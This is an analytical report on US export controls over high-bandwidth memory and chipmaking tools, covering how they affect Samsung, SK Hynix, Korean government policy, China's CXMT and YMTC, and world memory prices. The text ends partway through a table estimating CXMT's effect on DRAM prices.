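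Korean chipmakers could also hedge with Chinese tools. Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC make machines that etch silicon and deposit thin films on it, and they would welcome Korean customers. It takes months to show that a new tool works on a production line, so testing a Chinese machine in Xi'an or Dalian in advance would make a factory less vulnerable to a late American licence, even if the chipmaker never bought many. But BIS claims jurisdiction over some Chinese-made machines too, so a Korean company that relied on them could breach American rules.

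However, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* (Chen, 2026) reports that both companies are gradually replacing some Chinese-made tools with Korean, American and other ones in case Washington tightens its controls. Chinese tools protect a factory if Washington stops American shipments to China, but they become a liability if it starts to penalise companies for having Chinese equipment in their supply chains. A company that doesn't know which is more likely might reasonably use Chinese tools in China and remove them from its factories in Korea.

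The first of these hedges is more worrying for Washington. Every test at a Korean factory would give Chinese toolmakers experience with a demanding customer, and the equipment controls are partly meant to slow those toolmakers down.

### Strict licensing and unpredictable licensing

BIS's main public argument for strict licensing is that Korean companies shouldn't enjoy a privilege in China that their American competitors lack. The security argument seems stronger, because a machine in Dalian stays in China whoever owns the factory, and the Chinese engineers who learn to run it can later work for a Chinese memory maker. In a serious conflict, Beijing could also seize the plant.

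If Washington had given way over Dalian, it would also have set an awkward precedent. It had already allowed some Nvidia sales to China in return for a share of the proceeds. If a company could get an exception for chipmaking tools with a $45 billion factory, other foreign companies would have reason to offer investments too, and BIS would have trouble persuading anyone that its limits were about security.

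The opposing argument is that Washington is putting too much strain on companies it needs. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that the United States wants Korean chipmakers to invest in America while imposing heavy costs on their business in China. Lee points out that China's state-run Global Times quickly used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean companies to resist American pressure. The newspaper has an obvious interest in encouraging resistance, but it is exploiting a real grievance.

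A yearly licence is a weak basis for running a factory that should last for decades. If each renewal has a 90% chance, independent of the others, the chance of five in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance of ten in a row is 35%. A company facing those odds will hesitate to make an investment that takes ten years to pay back, even though it expects to get next year's licence.

Unpredictable licensing might also make Samsung and SK Hynix less willing to help with enforcement. Much of what they could do against HBM smuggling is voluntary, such as asking a chip designer to identify the buyers of its processors or reporting an odd order to BIS. A company that feels badly treated may do only what the law requires. The evidence for this is thin so far. New York lost a factory because of the dispute over Dalian, but both companies still say they follow the export rules, and neither has publicly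 linked its compliance to its licences.

Licensing can be both strict and predictable. BIS could refuse all expansion, define "upgrade" precisely, and license maintenance for five years at a time. The companies would dislike the limits but could plan around them. But a five-year licence would give Washington fewer chances to ask for something in return, and some of its influence now comes from the companies' uncertainty about next year.

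### Which threats are credible?

A threat is credible if the side making it would lose less by carrying it out than by backing down. By that standard, the most damaging threats are the least credible:

| Threat | Harm to the other side | Cost of carrying it out | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refuses expansion in China | Lost growth | Lost investment in the US | High |
| US refuses upgrades in China | Factories fall behind rivals | More sales for Chinese memory makers | Moderate |
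| US cuts off parts and servicing in China | Production stops | Higher memory prices worldwide | Low without a serious breach |
| US cuts off factories in Korea | Ruinous | Loss of most HBM for American AI chips | Very low |
| Korean company cancels a US factory | Lost jobs and investment | Lost tax credits, worse relations | High, but limited harm |
| Korean company stops voluntary help with enforcement | Less evidence for BIS | Small, since it is hard to prove | Fairly high |
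| Korean company refuses HBM to US buyers | Severe | Loss of its best customers | Very low |

Whether Washington can credibly threaten to cut off parts for a company's factories in China depends on what the company has done. Washington is unlikely to accept higher memory prices to punish a paperwork error. But if investigators found that managers at Samsung or SK Hynix had knowingly supplied Huawei, doing nothing would also be damaging, because every other exporter would notice. The threat should become more credible if TrendForce is right about 2027, because losing a Chinese factory's output would matter less to American buyers in a weak NAND market.

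Withholding voluntary help is a small threat, but for HBM it may be the most important one the Korean companies have. If a company chooses not to look closely at an order it could have recognised as suspicious, BIS may never find out. BIS could respond by making more of that help compulsory. Under validated end-user status, the factories in China needed American approval of their customers. BIS could attach a similar condition to the annual licences, requiring Samsung and SK Hynix to report who buys their HBM before they receive next year's parts for Xi'an or Dalian. The condition would be a small burden if their customers were genuine, and refusing would put their Chinese factories at risk.

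## Does Korea's reliance on chip income make it a less willing enforcer?

Korea's reliance on chip income probably makes its government reluctant to do more than American law demands, but it has not led Korea to defy the American restriction on HBM. Very little of the income depends on forbidden sales. In 2026 SK Hynix and Samsung can sell all the HBM they make to lawful buyers, so refusing Chinese buyers costs them almost nothing. Refusing would cost more in a glut, and Samsung's bad months in early 2025 give the only hint of how the two companies would behave then.

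### When a forbidden sale pays

A company gains less from a forbidden sale than the price suggests, because it can usually sell the same memory to someone else. If *n* is the number of stacks, *C* the price a forbidden buyer offers for each and *A* what the company would get from its best lawful alternative, the sale pays when

*n* × (*C* − *A*) > *p* × *F*,

where *p* is again the chance of punishment and *F* the cost of the penalty.

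Suppose a front company orders 100,000 stacks from a producer and resells them in China. All the prices here are invented:

| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Front company's offer per stack | $650 | $300 |
| Producer's best lawful alternative per stack | $600 | $100 |
| Producer's gain on 100,000 stacks | $5 million | $20 million |
| Resale price in China per stack | $3,000 | $500 |
| Front company's gain, before its other costs | $235 million | $20 million |

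If the producer expects a 5% chance of a $200 million penalty, the expected cost is $10 million. It would therefore lose by accepting the order in the shortage but gain in the glut. The front company gains in both cases, but nearly twelve times as much in the shortage.

The front company could share its profit by offering the producer $2,000 a stack. But everyone else pays $600, so a producer that accepted could hardly claim later to have suspected nothing. A producer that merely avoids asking questions therefore has to sell at close to the ordinary price.

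At present, the producers would gain little from forbidden sales even at grey-market prices, though a small dealer could make a fortune from a fraction of the same revenue. At the Shenzhen broker's price of about $4,000 a stack, a million stacks would bring in $4 billion. The Korean finance ministry expects SK Hynix and Samsung to make a combined operating profit of 638 trillion won (about $470 billion) in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The forbidden sales would add less than 1% to that profit, even if the stacks cost nothing to make and had no other buyers.

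Because producers and middlemen respond to the price cycle in opposite ways, BIS has most reason to watch middlemen during a shortage and the producers' own sales during a glut.

A producer also loses less by checking its customers during a shortage. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* (2026) reports that closer American scrutiny could force Samsung and SK Hynix to do more to verify who uses their products and where the products go next, which would raise costs and delay shipments. In a shortage, a producer can drop a doubtful order and sell to another customer, but in a glut the delay might lose it the sale.

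However, Washington can punish a Korean company more easily in a glut, because American buyers can then do without some of its memory. If the penalty in the example were $500 million during the glut, the producer's expected cost would be $25 million, and it would do better to refuse the order after all.

### Samsung without Western buyers

Samsung had something like a glut of its own in 2024 because, despite worldwide demand for HBM, it had trouble getting Nvidia and other Western designers to approve its stacks. China provided about 30% of its HBM revenue in the first half of the year, according to a Reuters report summarised in TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024). A fuller version of the story, The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (2024), adds that even Haawking, a chip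 design start-up, had ordered some. Tsai reported that experts advised Samsung to win orders from Nvidia and catch up technologically, neither of which it could do quickly.

Samsung's sales to China in 2024 were evidence that it wanted Chinese customers, but not that it would break a rule to keep them. The sales are also easy to exaggerate. Pan reported in *China spends big on Samsung, SK Hynix chips in first half* that Samsung's revenue from China rose 82% in the first half of 2024 and SK Hynix's rose 122%. But SK Hynix sold most of its HBM to American companies, so much of the growth must have come from ordinary memory, as buyers stocked up and the market recovered from its 2023 slump.

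The early months of 2025 are a better test, because the ban was in force and Samsung still lacked Western customers. Samsung's share of world HBM revenue was only 15% in the second quarter, which suggests it gave up most of its Chinese sales before it had anything to replace them.

Korean trade figures are weaker evidence of compliance than they appear. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* reported that chip exports to China fell 22.5% in January 2025 and 31.8% in February, and attributed most of the decline to the HBM restriction. Exports fell by about $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion from a year earlier. Outside the December rush, Samsung had been shipping perhaps 490,000 HBM stacks a month directly to China. Even at $500 each, these would have been worth $245 million, less than a sixth of the fall in either month. Most of the decline must have had other causes, such as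 lower prices for ordinary memory or customers using up stockpiles.

SemiAnalysis alleged a Taiwanese trade in Samsung's HBM2E that also dates from those months. Nobody has shown that Samsung knew about it, but a producer with unsold memory has less reason to ask why a customer wants it.

Samsung no longer has that problem. It has caught up in HBM4, and *Samsung leadership shake-up names new memory and mobile chiefs* (Popa, 2026) mentions a reported plan to make HBM for AMD and Nvidia at a second factory in Texas. Korean memory still reaches China, but dealers and packaging firms appear to be responsible. Samsung's compliance in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what it would do if its lawful customers stopped buying.

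Korea's reliance on chip income could make it a less willing enforcer within a few years. The Bank of Korea, the central bank, has modelled a downturn in which AI investment slows, financing gets harder and Chinese companies produce more memory. Memory prices would then be 15% below the bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028 (홍, 2026, *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러*). Lower prices alone would not make forbidden sales attractive, since Chinese buyers would probably pay less too. A producer would be tempted once it had memory stacks that no lawful customer would buy, though long-term contracts should delay that for some of its output.

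### What the government stands to lose

The South Korean government depends on chips almost as heavily as the companies do. The finance ministry expects corporate tax to bring in 136.4 trillion won in 2026, up 61%. The forecast for 2027 is 216.7 trillion won, which would be more than the government collects in personal income tax (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). Computers, electronics and optical devices, which include chips, averaged 7.5% of the economy between 2022 and 2025. In the first half of 2026, they made up 20.7% (이, 2026, *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*).

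Growth depends on chips too. Lee (2026), in *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*, reports that in November the Bank of Korea raised its 2027 growth forecast from 2.9% to 4.1%, its largest upward revision for a following year since it began making such forecasts in 2008. In the bank's downturn scenario, growth would be 3.4% in 2027 and 2.1% in 2028.

But the HBM restriction threatens very little of this. If China bought the same mix of memory as everyone else, the ban would cost Korea about $2.3 billion of sales there a month, or $27.6 billion a year. Suppose the companies could sell none of that memory elsewhere, and that half of the revenue would have been profit, taxed at 25%. The government would lose

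$27.6 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ $3.5 billion,

or about 2% of the corporate tax it expects in 2027. In a shortage it loses almost nothing. Seoul has far more to fear from a fall in memory prices, or from a quarrel with a government that can disrupt its ordinary chip trade.

### Seoul's public position

In early 2024, long before the HBM ban, Washington was pressing South Korea to tighten its own controls on chip technology for China. Fortune's *US pushes South Korea tighten export controls chips China* (2024) reported that Trade Minister Cheong Inkyo preferred to review such controls through a multinational framework, which would have kept Seoul from appearing to act at Washington's request.

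That September Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, publicly asked Samsung and SK Hynix to keep their HBM for the United States and its allies. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Urges South Korea to Tighten Chip Export Controls to China* (2024), Cheong replied that Seoul would discuss the matter, but that export controls had a large effect on Korean companies and the economy. A Korean state research institute said more bluntly that South Korea could not follow Japan and the Netherlands in fully aligning with American controls because it relied too much on exports to China.

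The Korean government did not oppose the ban when it came in December. The trade ministry expected some effect on HBM producers but thought it could limit the damage by switching to exports that the American rules still permitted, Lokmat Times reported. It also opened a consultation service for affected companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*. The ministry was helping companies adjust to the American rule, although it had not adopted one of its own.

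Since 2022, Korea has mostly asked Washington for permission to keep Korean factories in China running, first through waivers and then through licences. Because it wants a new licence every year, it has a reason to avoid arguing about the HBM ban, particularly when it is losing so little from it.

### THAAD, Micron and Chinese retaliation

China has punished South Korea before for siding with the United States. In 2016 Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, as protection against North Korea. Beijing objected that the system's radar could see into China. During the deployment in 2017, Chinese authorities stopped group tours to South Korea and closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China, because the Korean company had provided the land. That October Seoul kept the first THAAD battery but said it was not considering more, and the two governments agreed to repair relations.

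Beijing left Korean memory alone during the dispute because Chinese electronics factories needed it, while Chinese tourists and shoppers could easily go elsewhere. If China retaliated over HBM in the same way, Korean hotels and cosmetics companies might suffer more than Samsung, so the Korean government has to worry about losses that the chipmakers can ignore.

The Micron dispute of 2023 involved the chipmakers more directly. The Korea Times' *US urges Korea not to fill chip shortfalls in China* (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that Washington had asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to fill any resulting shortfall if Beijing banned the American company's memory, a step Beijing was considering. *S.Korea wary of tougher US anti-China moves for chipmakers* (Hwang and Jang, 2023) called the request the first known case of Washington asking an ally for specific action of this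 kind. The Asia Business Daily's *US Requests Korea to Refrain from Replacing Chinese Semiconductor Supply* reported that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of bullying.

In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. The Financial Times reported that Seoul had signalled it would let Korean companies take over Micron's lost business. The government denied this and said it had announced no formal position. BusinessMirror's *South Korea to avoid cashing in on China's US chipmaker ban* (2023) reported that Korea would hold back from taking the business. Troy Stangarone of the Korea Economic Institute, a Washington think tank, told the paper that a wider ban would put South Korea in "the worst of both worlds", since China might punish it for holding back, as it had punished Korea over THAAD, a US missile defence system.

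Washington made its request during a memory slump, when Korean chipmakers were losing money and could have used the sales. Their response would be a good test of Korean restraint, but no one knows how many of Micron's customers they took. The rise in their Chinese revenue a year later doesn't show this, because the whole market had recovered by then.

Since April 2026 China has had a more direct way to punish a company that complies. *美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권* (정, 2026) describes a US government warning about six new Chinese laws and regulations. One, State Council Order 835, lets Beijing punish companies for cooperating with foreign laws or sanctions that it considers harmful to China. Beijing can freeze their assets in China and restrict their trade and investment there, and Chinese companies can sue them for damages. A second order lets officials investigate a foreign company that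 cuts off Chinese customers in breach of normal market principles.

Samsung and SK Hynix both have large factories in China that Beijing could target. So far, though, 정 reports only two uses of Order 835. Beijing forbade companies and individuals to cooperate with EU subsidy investigations into the scanner maker Nuctech in May and the retailer JD.com in August. A similar order could stop a Korean company's Chinese office from giving BIS a customer's records. That would weaken detection even if the company never made a forbidden sale.

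Beijing still has reasons to be careful. Samsung and SK Hynix together supplied about half of China's NAND in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures 정 cites from the research firm Omdia. Seizing a Korean factory would hurt Chinese electronics companies and discourage other foreign investors.

### Losing a market or losing the tools

Dependence on chips gives Seoul a reason to avoid offending China, its largest customer. But South Korea makes those chips with American tools, which gives it a reason to obey Washington. A rough comparison of the worst cases favours Washington. Korea sold about $22 billion of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong in October, out of roughly $56 billion worldwide. A complete Chinese boycott would put two-fifths of its chip exports at risk, whereas a complete loss of American tools, parts and servicing would eventually threaten nearly all of them. If Seoul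 cared only about chip exports, it would have to think the boycott at least

56 ÷ 22 ≈ 2.5

times as likely as the American cut-off before giving priority to Beijing. In a shortage the ratio would have to be higher still, because Korea could sell much of the memory that China refused to other buyers.

Either extreme would badly hurt the country that imposed it, so Seoul probably worries more about smaller penalties, and Washington has plenty of those. In November the US Trade Representative proposed raising the total tariff on Korean goods to 15%, and warned that it could reach 25% if talks did not resolve American fears of a chip glut. *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (Yi, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung responded by defending state support for new chip factories. *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026) cites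 an industry source who said in July that Washington wanted a share of the chipmakers' "excess profits".

Both demands are unrelated to export controls, but they give Seoul a reason to avoid starting another dispute. They may also reduce its goodwill. A government that expects higher tariffs whatever it does about smuggling has less reason to act against it.

### Korean conduct since 2022

The chipmakers have generally behaved as if they fear losing American tools more than losing Chinese customers. In November 2024, after Washington ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for China, Samsung's foundry sent its own Chinese customers a similar notice, according to TechNode's *Samsung joins TSMC to halt supply of sub 7nm chips to China* (2024). Samsung declined to comment. If the report is right, the company either received a similar order or went further than it had to. The halt cannot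 have been complete and permanent, since two years later Samsung still had shipments for Chinese customers, which it suspended within days of BIS's new rule. It then applied for licences.

The US blacklist also contains little sign that Washington distrusts Korea. The organisations that BIS added in December 2024 included two companies in Korea, ACM Research Korea and Empyrean Korea (The Korea Times, 2024). Neither is a Korean-owned chipmaker. Empyrean's parent is a Chinese maker of chip-design software, and ACM Research is an American maker of chipmaking equipment that does most of its business in China.

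Seoul's conduct fits both readings. It has let American law govern Korean companies without publicly resisting, as a country afraid of losing American tools would. But it has avoided passing its own HBM ban, and it answers American requests by talking about consultation and multinational frameworks, which makes sense if it wants to be able to tell Beijing that the rules are not Korean.

This arrangement works well enough for direct sales by Samsung and SK Hynix, which have their own reasons to obey BIS, but less well for sales through middlemen. Without a Korean ban, a small dealer in Korea can break the American rule without necessarily breaking a Korean one, and customs officers may have no grounds to hold the shipment. Seoul could prevent this with a new rule or its existing catch-all powers, but it would then have to defend the decision to Beijing as its own.

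## Do the controls strengthen Chinese competitors or raise memory prices?

The controls have given Chinese memory makers a home market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with little lawful foreign competition. But so far they have contributed little to those companies' growth, and probably only a small part of the rise in memory prices. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, earned its record profits in 2026 from ordinary memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix can still sell in China. The ban on HBM will matter more to CXMT now, because China's stockpile of foreign HBM is running out just as CXMT begins to make its own.

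### A company older than the controls

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces CXMT to a project that the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched in 2016, six years before the first broad American chip controls. City funds paid 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the first phase and stayed invested while the company built up losses of almost 37 billion yuan. CXMT licensed the patents of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired engineers from Qimonda, American companies and Samsung. Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

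CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, and the memory boom has since greatly increased its earnings. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), more than seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). Its shareholders' profit for the quarter was 54.4 billion yuan, about four-fifths of the 66.6 billion yuan it had raised in a Shanghai stock offering in July.

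Most of this growth came from prices. In the first quarter of 2026, CXMT shipped 11% more bits than in the previous quarter and charged 57% more for each, so on a logarithmic scale price accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. Wang and colleagues estimate that a bit of DDR5 still costs CXMT over 30% more to make than it costs the three market leaders. They expect the following production capacity, in thousands of wafers a month:

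| Company | End of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720 | 50 | 110 |
| SK Hynix | 595 | 60 | 90 |
| Micron | 385 | 90 | 115 |
| CXMT | 350 | 70 | 80 |

CXMT's prospectus, which planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan, does not mention HBM. The company now has plenty of money for it anyway.

### Is CXMT making HBM in volume?

CXMT has started to make HBM3E for sale, but probably not yet in large quantities. 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026) relays a Morgan Stanley report that mass production began in November with a yield of about 40%. In late November, Downing reported that no Chinese company had HBM in volume. Both can be right if CXMT's production line is running but producing very little. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes the output as small quantities, and in October Reuters' sources had expected only limited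 production.

Estimates of the yield differ. 林 (2026), in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, reports that the Japanese bank Nomura put it at about 25% after final testing, two days before Morgan Stanley published its 40%. In June, Wang and colleagues had also arrived at about 25%, for the older HBM3, by multiplying the yield of the DRAM dies by the yield of stacking them:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25.

If Morgan Stanley's 40% yield refers to the dies alone, a stacking yield of 63% would bring it down to Nomura's figure. If it refers to finished stacks, CXMT would get 1.6 times as much HBM from each wafer as Nomura estimates.

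Either figure would be respectable for early production. Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly began HBM3E production in 2024 with yields of 10% to 20% and have since reached about 70%, although neither publishes its yields. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT's yields to reach 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027.

In *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, 장 (2026) cites a Reuters source who said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the previous generation, in tests. If the source meant bandwidth, CXMT's chips would be about a third below HBM3E's level, based on the maximum ratings for the two generations.

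Morgan Stanley expects Chinese HBM3E to go into about 800,000 accelerators in 2027, fewer than 20% of the AI chips China ships that year. Even with eight stacks each, those accelerators would need only 6.4 million stacks, fewer than Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 alone. CXMT also now expects to finish a 17.1 billion yuan HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai at the end of 2026 instead of the middle of the year.

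### How long will the chokepoint last?

Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. The projection counts only Chinese HBM on Huawei's side, so it depends mostly on how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast, which rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

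Because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, the chips of 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises evenly from one year-end to the next, those wafers average about 9,000 a month. The equivalent figure for the chips of 2028 is about 60,000, or 6.5 times as many. Epoch also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, so Huawei's supply of wafers grows

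6.5 × 65 ÷ 75 ≈ 5.6 times.

The gap itself shrinks by a factor of 73 ÷ 11, or 6.6. The small remaining difference is the net effect of CXMT's improving yields and the growth in Nvidia's own supply, which partly cancel out. (Nvidia's supply grows more slowly than the world's, since Epoch expects its share of all HBM to fall from 52% to 44%.)

The projection's accuracy therefore depends on the wafer forecast. If CXMT devoted half as many wafers to HBM as SemiAnalysis expects, the gap in 2028 would be about 22 times instead of 11. That could easily happen, because CXMT currently earns higher margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the company to make so much HBM partly because they expect the Chinese government to push it to do so.

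In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, compared with about 1 million in 2028. The ban on Korean HBM would then hold back far fewer Chinese chips, although Huawei would still be well behind Nvidia.

The best memory should remain scarce for longer. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind, and Huawei's plans for its 2028 accelerator suggest the company expects to use memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4. SK Hynix and Samsung are already selling HBM4. Chinese production probably won't seriously weaken Washington's control over how much HBM China can get until about 2028, or its control over the newest generation until some years later.

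### Does the ban give CXMT customers?

Critics of export controls often argue that keeping foreign products out creates protected demand for domestic companies that could not have won the market themselves. The argument is stronger for HBM than for most products. Wang and colleagues think Chinese accelerator designers would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it. Without the ban, CXMT would have to compete with Samsung's memory while most of its own stacks were failing.

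The ban also raises the price CXMT can charge. A wafer of ordinary DRAM produces more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so HBM brings in more revenue per wafer only if

price of HBM per gigabyte > 3 × price of ordinary DRAM per gigabyte.

At November's contract price of $51 for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, ordinary DRAM costs $25.50 per gigabyte. For CXMT to earn more from HBM than from DDR5, HBM would have to sell for more than $76.50 per gigabyte, or about $1,840 for a 24 GB stack, and more if CXMT loses more HBM than DDR5 to defects. The Shenzhen broker's price for smuggled HBM3E was about $4,000. Buyers outside China pay a fraction of Chinese grey-market prices, so a lawful stack may well cost less than $1,840. If so, CXMT would earn less from HBM than from DDR5 at world prices, but more at Chinese prices. Hüber's *20-30 % Yield* likewise reports that CXMT's low-yield production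 could be profitable because HBM is so hard to get in China.

Defenders of the controls usually reply that Beijing wanted its own memory industry anyway. CXMT's history supports this, and so does the market for ordinary memory. Korean companies are free to sell DRAM to most Chinese buyers, yet CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

CXMT was also slow to take advantage of the ban. At the end of 2025, a year after the ban began, the company was using only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM. But Chinese chip designers still had millions of Korean stacks in storage then, so they had little reason to accept CXMT's. Samsung's rush of shipments in December 2024 therefore delayed both the shortage and the protection from Korean competition that the ban gave CXMT. Now that the stockpile is nearly gone, designers including Cambricon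 and T-Head have begun testing CXMT's memory. T-Head is the chip unit of Alibaba, which owns almost 4% of CXMT.

Those tests are probably the ban's greatest benefit to CXMT. State funds can pay for machines, but a memory maker also needs customers who will tolerate faults and help find them. Samsung spent a long time trying to get Nvidia to approve its HBM, while Nvidia could buy from SK Hynix instead. Chinese chip designers have no such alternative at a reasonable price. The ban has probably brought large-scale Chinese HBM production forward, perhaps by a year or more, though nobody has a good estimate.

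### What the tool controls slow down

The controls on chipmaking equipment have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for CXMT to serve the market that the HBM ban protects. CXMT has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Micron made a comparable generation of DRAM without them, but Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have growing difficulty, particularly with the large, demanding dies used in HBM.

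CXMT can make up for poor yields by processing more wafers. Wang and colleagues expect it to have 17% of the world's DRAM capacity at the end of 2027 but to ship only 12% of the bits that year. By that estimate, a CXMT wafer produces about two-thirds as many bits as a competitor's:

(12 ÷ 17) ÷ (88 ÷ 83) ≈ 0.67.

The controls can't explain all of this difference, since CXMT is a young company and would have lagged without them. They have also failed to stop it from adding capacity for about 85,000 wafers a month in 2026. It must have equipped those lines with foreign machines it stockpiled before the rules tightened, foreign machines that companies are still allowed to sell it, or Chinese machines.

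China's main NAND maker, YMTC, is harder for supporters of the controls to explain. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022, which cut it off from American tools. Four years later it ranks third in the world by NAND shipments, and Li (2026), in *China memory catch-up broadens*, reports that it is approaching SK Hynix in NAND revenue. The Korean brokerage Hana Securities expects YMTC to expand from 200,000 wafers a month to 270,000 during 2027, and Samsung from 310,000 to 320,000, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 中 메모리 반도체 역습…2027년 글로벌 공급 판도 흔든다*.

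NAND is easier to make without American help than HBM, because makers improve it mainly by adding layers and do not need extreme ultraviolet machines. YMTC's growth therefore does not show that CXMT could do the same in HBM. It does suggest that losing American tools also creates protected demand for Chinese toolmakers. Chen reports that AMEC, which makes etching machines, has record orders.

### Blacklisting CXMT

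CXMT was not among the 140 organisations that BIS added to the Entity List in December 2024, and policymakers in Washington have argued since then about whether to add it. Existing rules already require a licence to send it equipment for advanced DRAM. A listing would extend that requirement to everything under American jurisdiction, including parts and software for its older production lines. BIS can't easily check whether a machine delivered for an older line stays there, and a listing would close that gap. It would also slow CXMT's progress in HBM, which needs the same kinds of machines as its other DRAM.

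Memory buyers would bear the main cost of listing CXMT. The company accounts for 70,000 of the 270,000 wafers a month that the four largest DRAM makers are due to add in 2027, or 26%. At two-thirds of its competitors' output per wafer, CXMT would supply about 19% of the memory made from those new wafers. A listing that froze its expansion would remove that supply in a year when Morgan Stanley already expects DRAM production to fall 15% short of demand. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would profit from the higher prices.

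A listing might also achieve less than it appears to, because Japanese and Dutch companies could keep supplying CXMT unless their governments joined in, and CXMT would have a strong incentive to switch to Chinese tools faster. A listing would hurt CXMT most if BIS imposed it with little warning and allied governments followed quickly, which they have rarely done.

### Restricting bonding tools

Hybrid bonding raises a similar question about a different set of machines. It joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly, without solder, and so allows many more connections in the same area. YMTC already uses it to bond memory cells to their control circuits, and Huawei plans to use it to stack logic dies. Epoch AI finds that most of the tools involved are outside the export controls:

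| Step | Main suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding dies to a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | No |
| Inspecting the bond | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

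Chinese companies seem to be buying hybrid bonders before any new control takes effect. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from roughly 27% in the first half of the year. Besi also sells other machines, however, and Epoch calls the signal noisy. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, unveiled its own hybrid bonder in March 2026. A new control would therefore have the most effect if it came soon, and it would need the cooperation of Austria and the Netherlands.

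For HBM, however, such a control would do little at first. Today's stacks use tiny solder bumps, so CXMT can make HBM3E without hybrid bonders. The holes through each die matter more at present, and Tokyo Electron can sell a machine for etching them that Lam can't. Persuading Japan to match the American rule on that machine might slow CXMT's HBM sooner than a ban on bonding tools would.

### China's draft control on memory technology

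林 cites Korean media reports that the Chinese government is drafting an export control on Xtacking, YMTC's method of building memory cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonding them together. Samsung and SK Hynix want the technology to make NAND with 300 to 400 layers. 林 says both companies have licensed it, but Chen reported a few weeks earlier that Samsung had a licence and SK Hynix was reportedly in talks.

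A rule of this kind could stop YMTC's engineers from helping Korean companies to use the invention, and it might require Beijing's approval for new or extended patent licences. The invention would still be public, because patents are, but a company that used it without a licence would risk being sued, as YMTC has sued Micron. SK Hynix would have more to lose than Samsung if it has not yet signed a licence.

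The draft matters because it would let Beijing withhold licences, as well as access to the Chinese market, from Samsung and SK Hynix, though it does not affect HBM directly. Chinese officials could, for example, approve a licence on the understanding that the company keeps supplying Chinese customers with everything American law allows. Because the rule is only a draft, Beijing may also intend it partly as a warning while Washington debates further controls.

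### Why memory became expensive

AI demand is the main reason memory prices rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the shortage to models that reason at length and to AI agents, both of which use a lot of memory. They expect servers and HBM to take well over half of all DRAM by the end of 2027. HBM worsens the shortage of ordinary memory because each gigabyte uses wafer space that could have produced about three gigabytes of DDR5.

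The timing also suggests that demand drove up prices. The HBM ban and the main tool controls were already in force in October 2025, before the price of an 8-gigabit DRAM chip rose from about $7 to $27.50 in a year. The controls had hardly changed, so they can't explain a nearly fourfold rise by themselves, but they may have limited how much Chinese factories could relieve the shortage.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose demand is so inflexible that each 1% of extra DRAM lowers the price by about 5%. Using the capacities expected for the end of 2026, and counting a CXMT wafer as two-thirds of a competitor's, the price in October would have been:

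| What CXMT might have done without controls | Extra DRAM worldwide | Price of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 0% | $27.50 |
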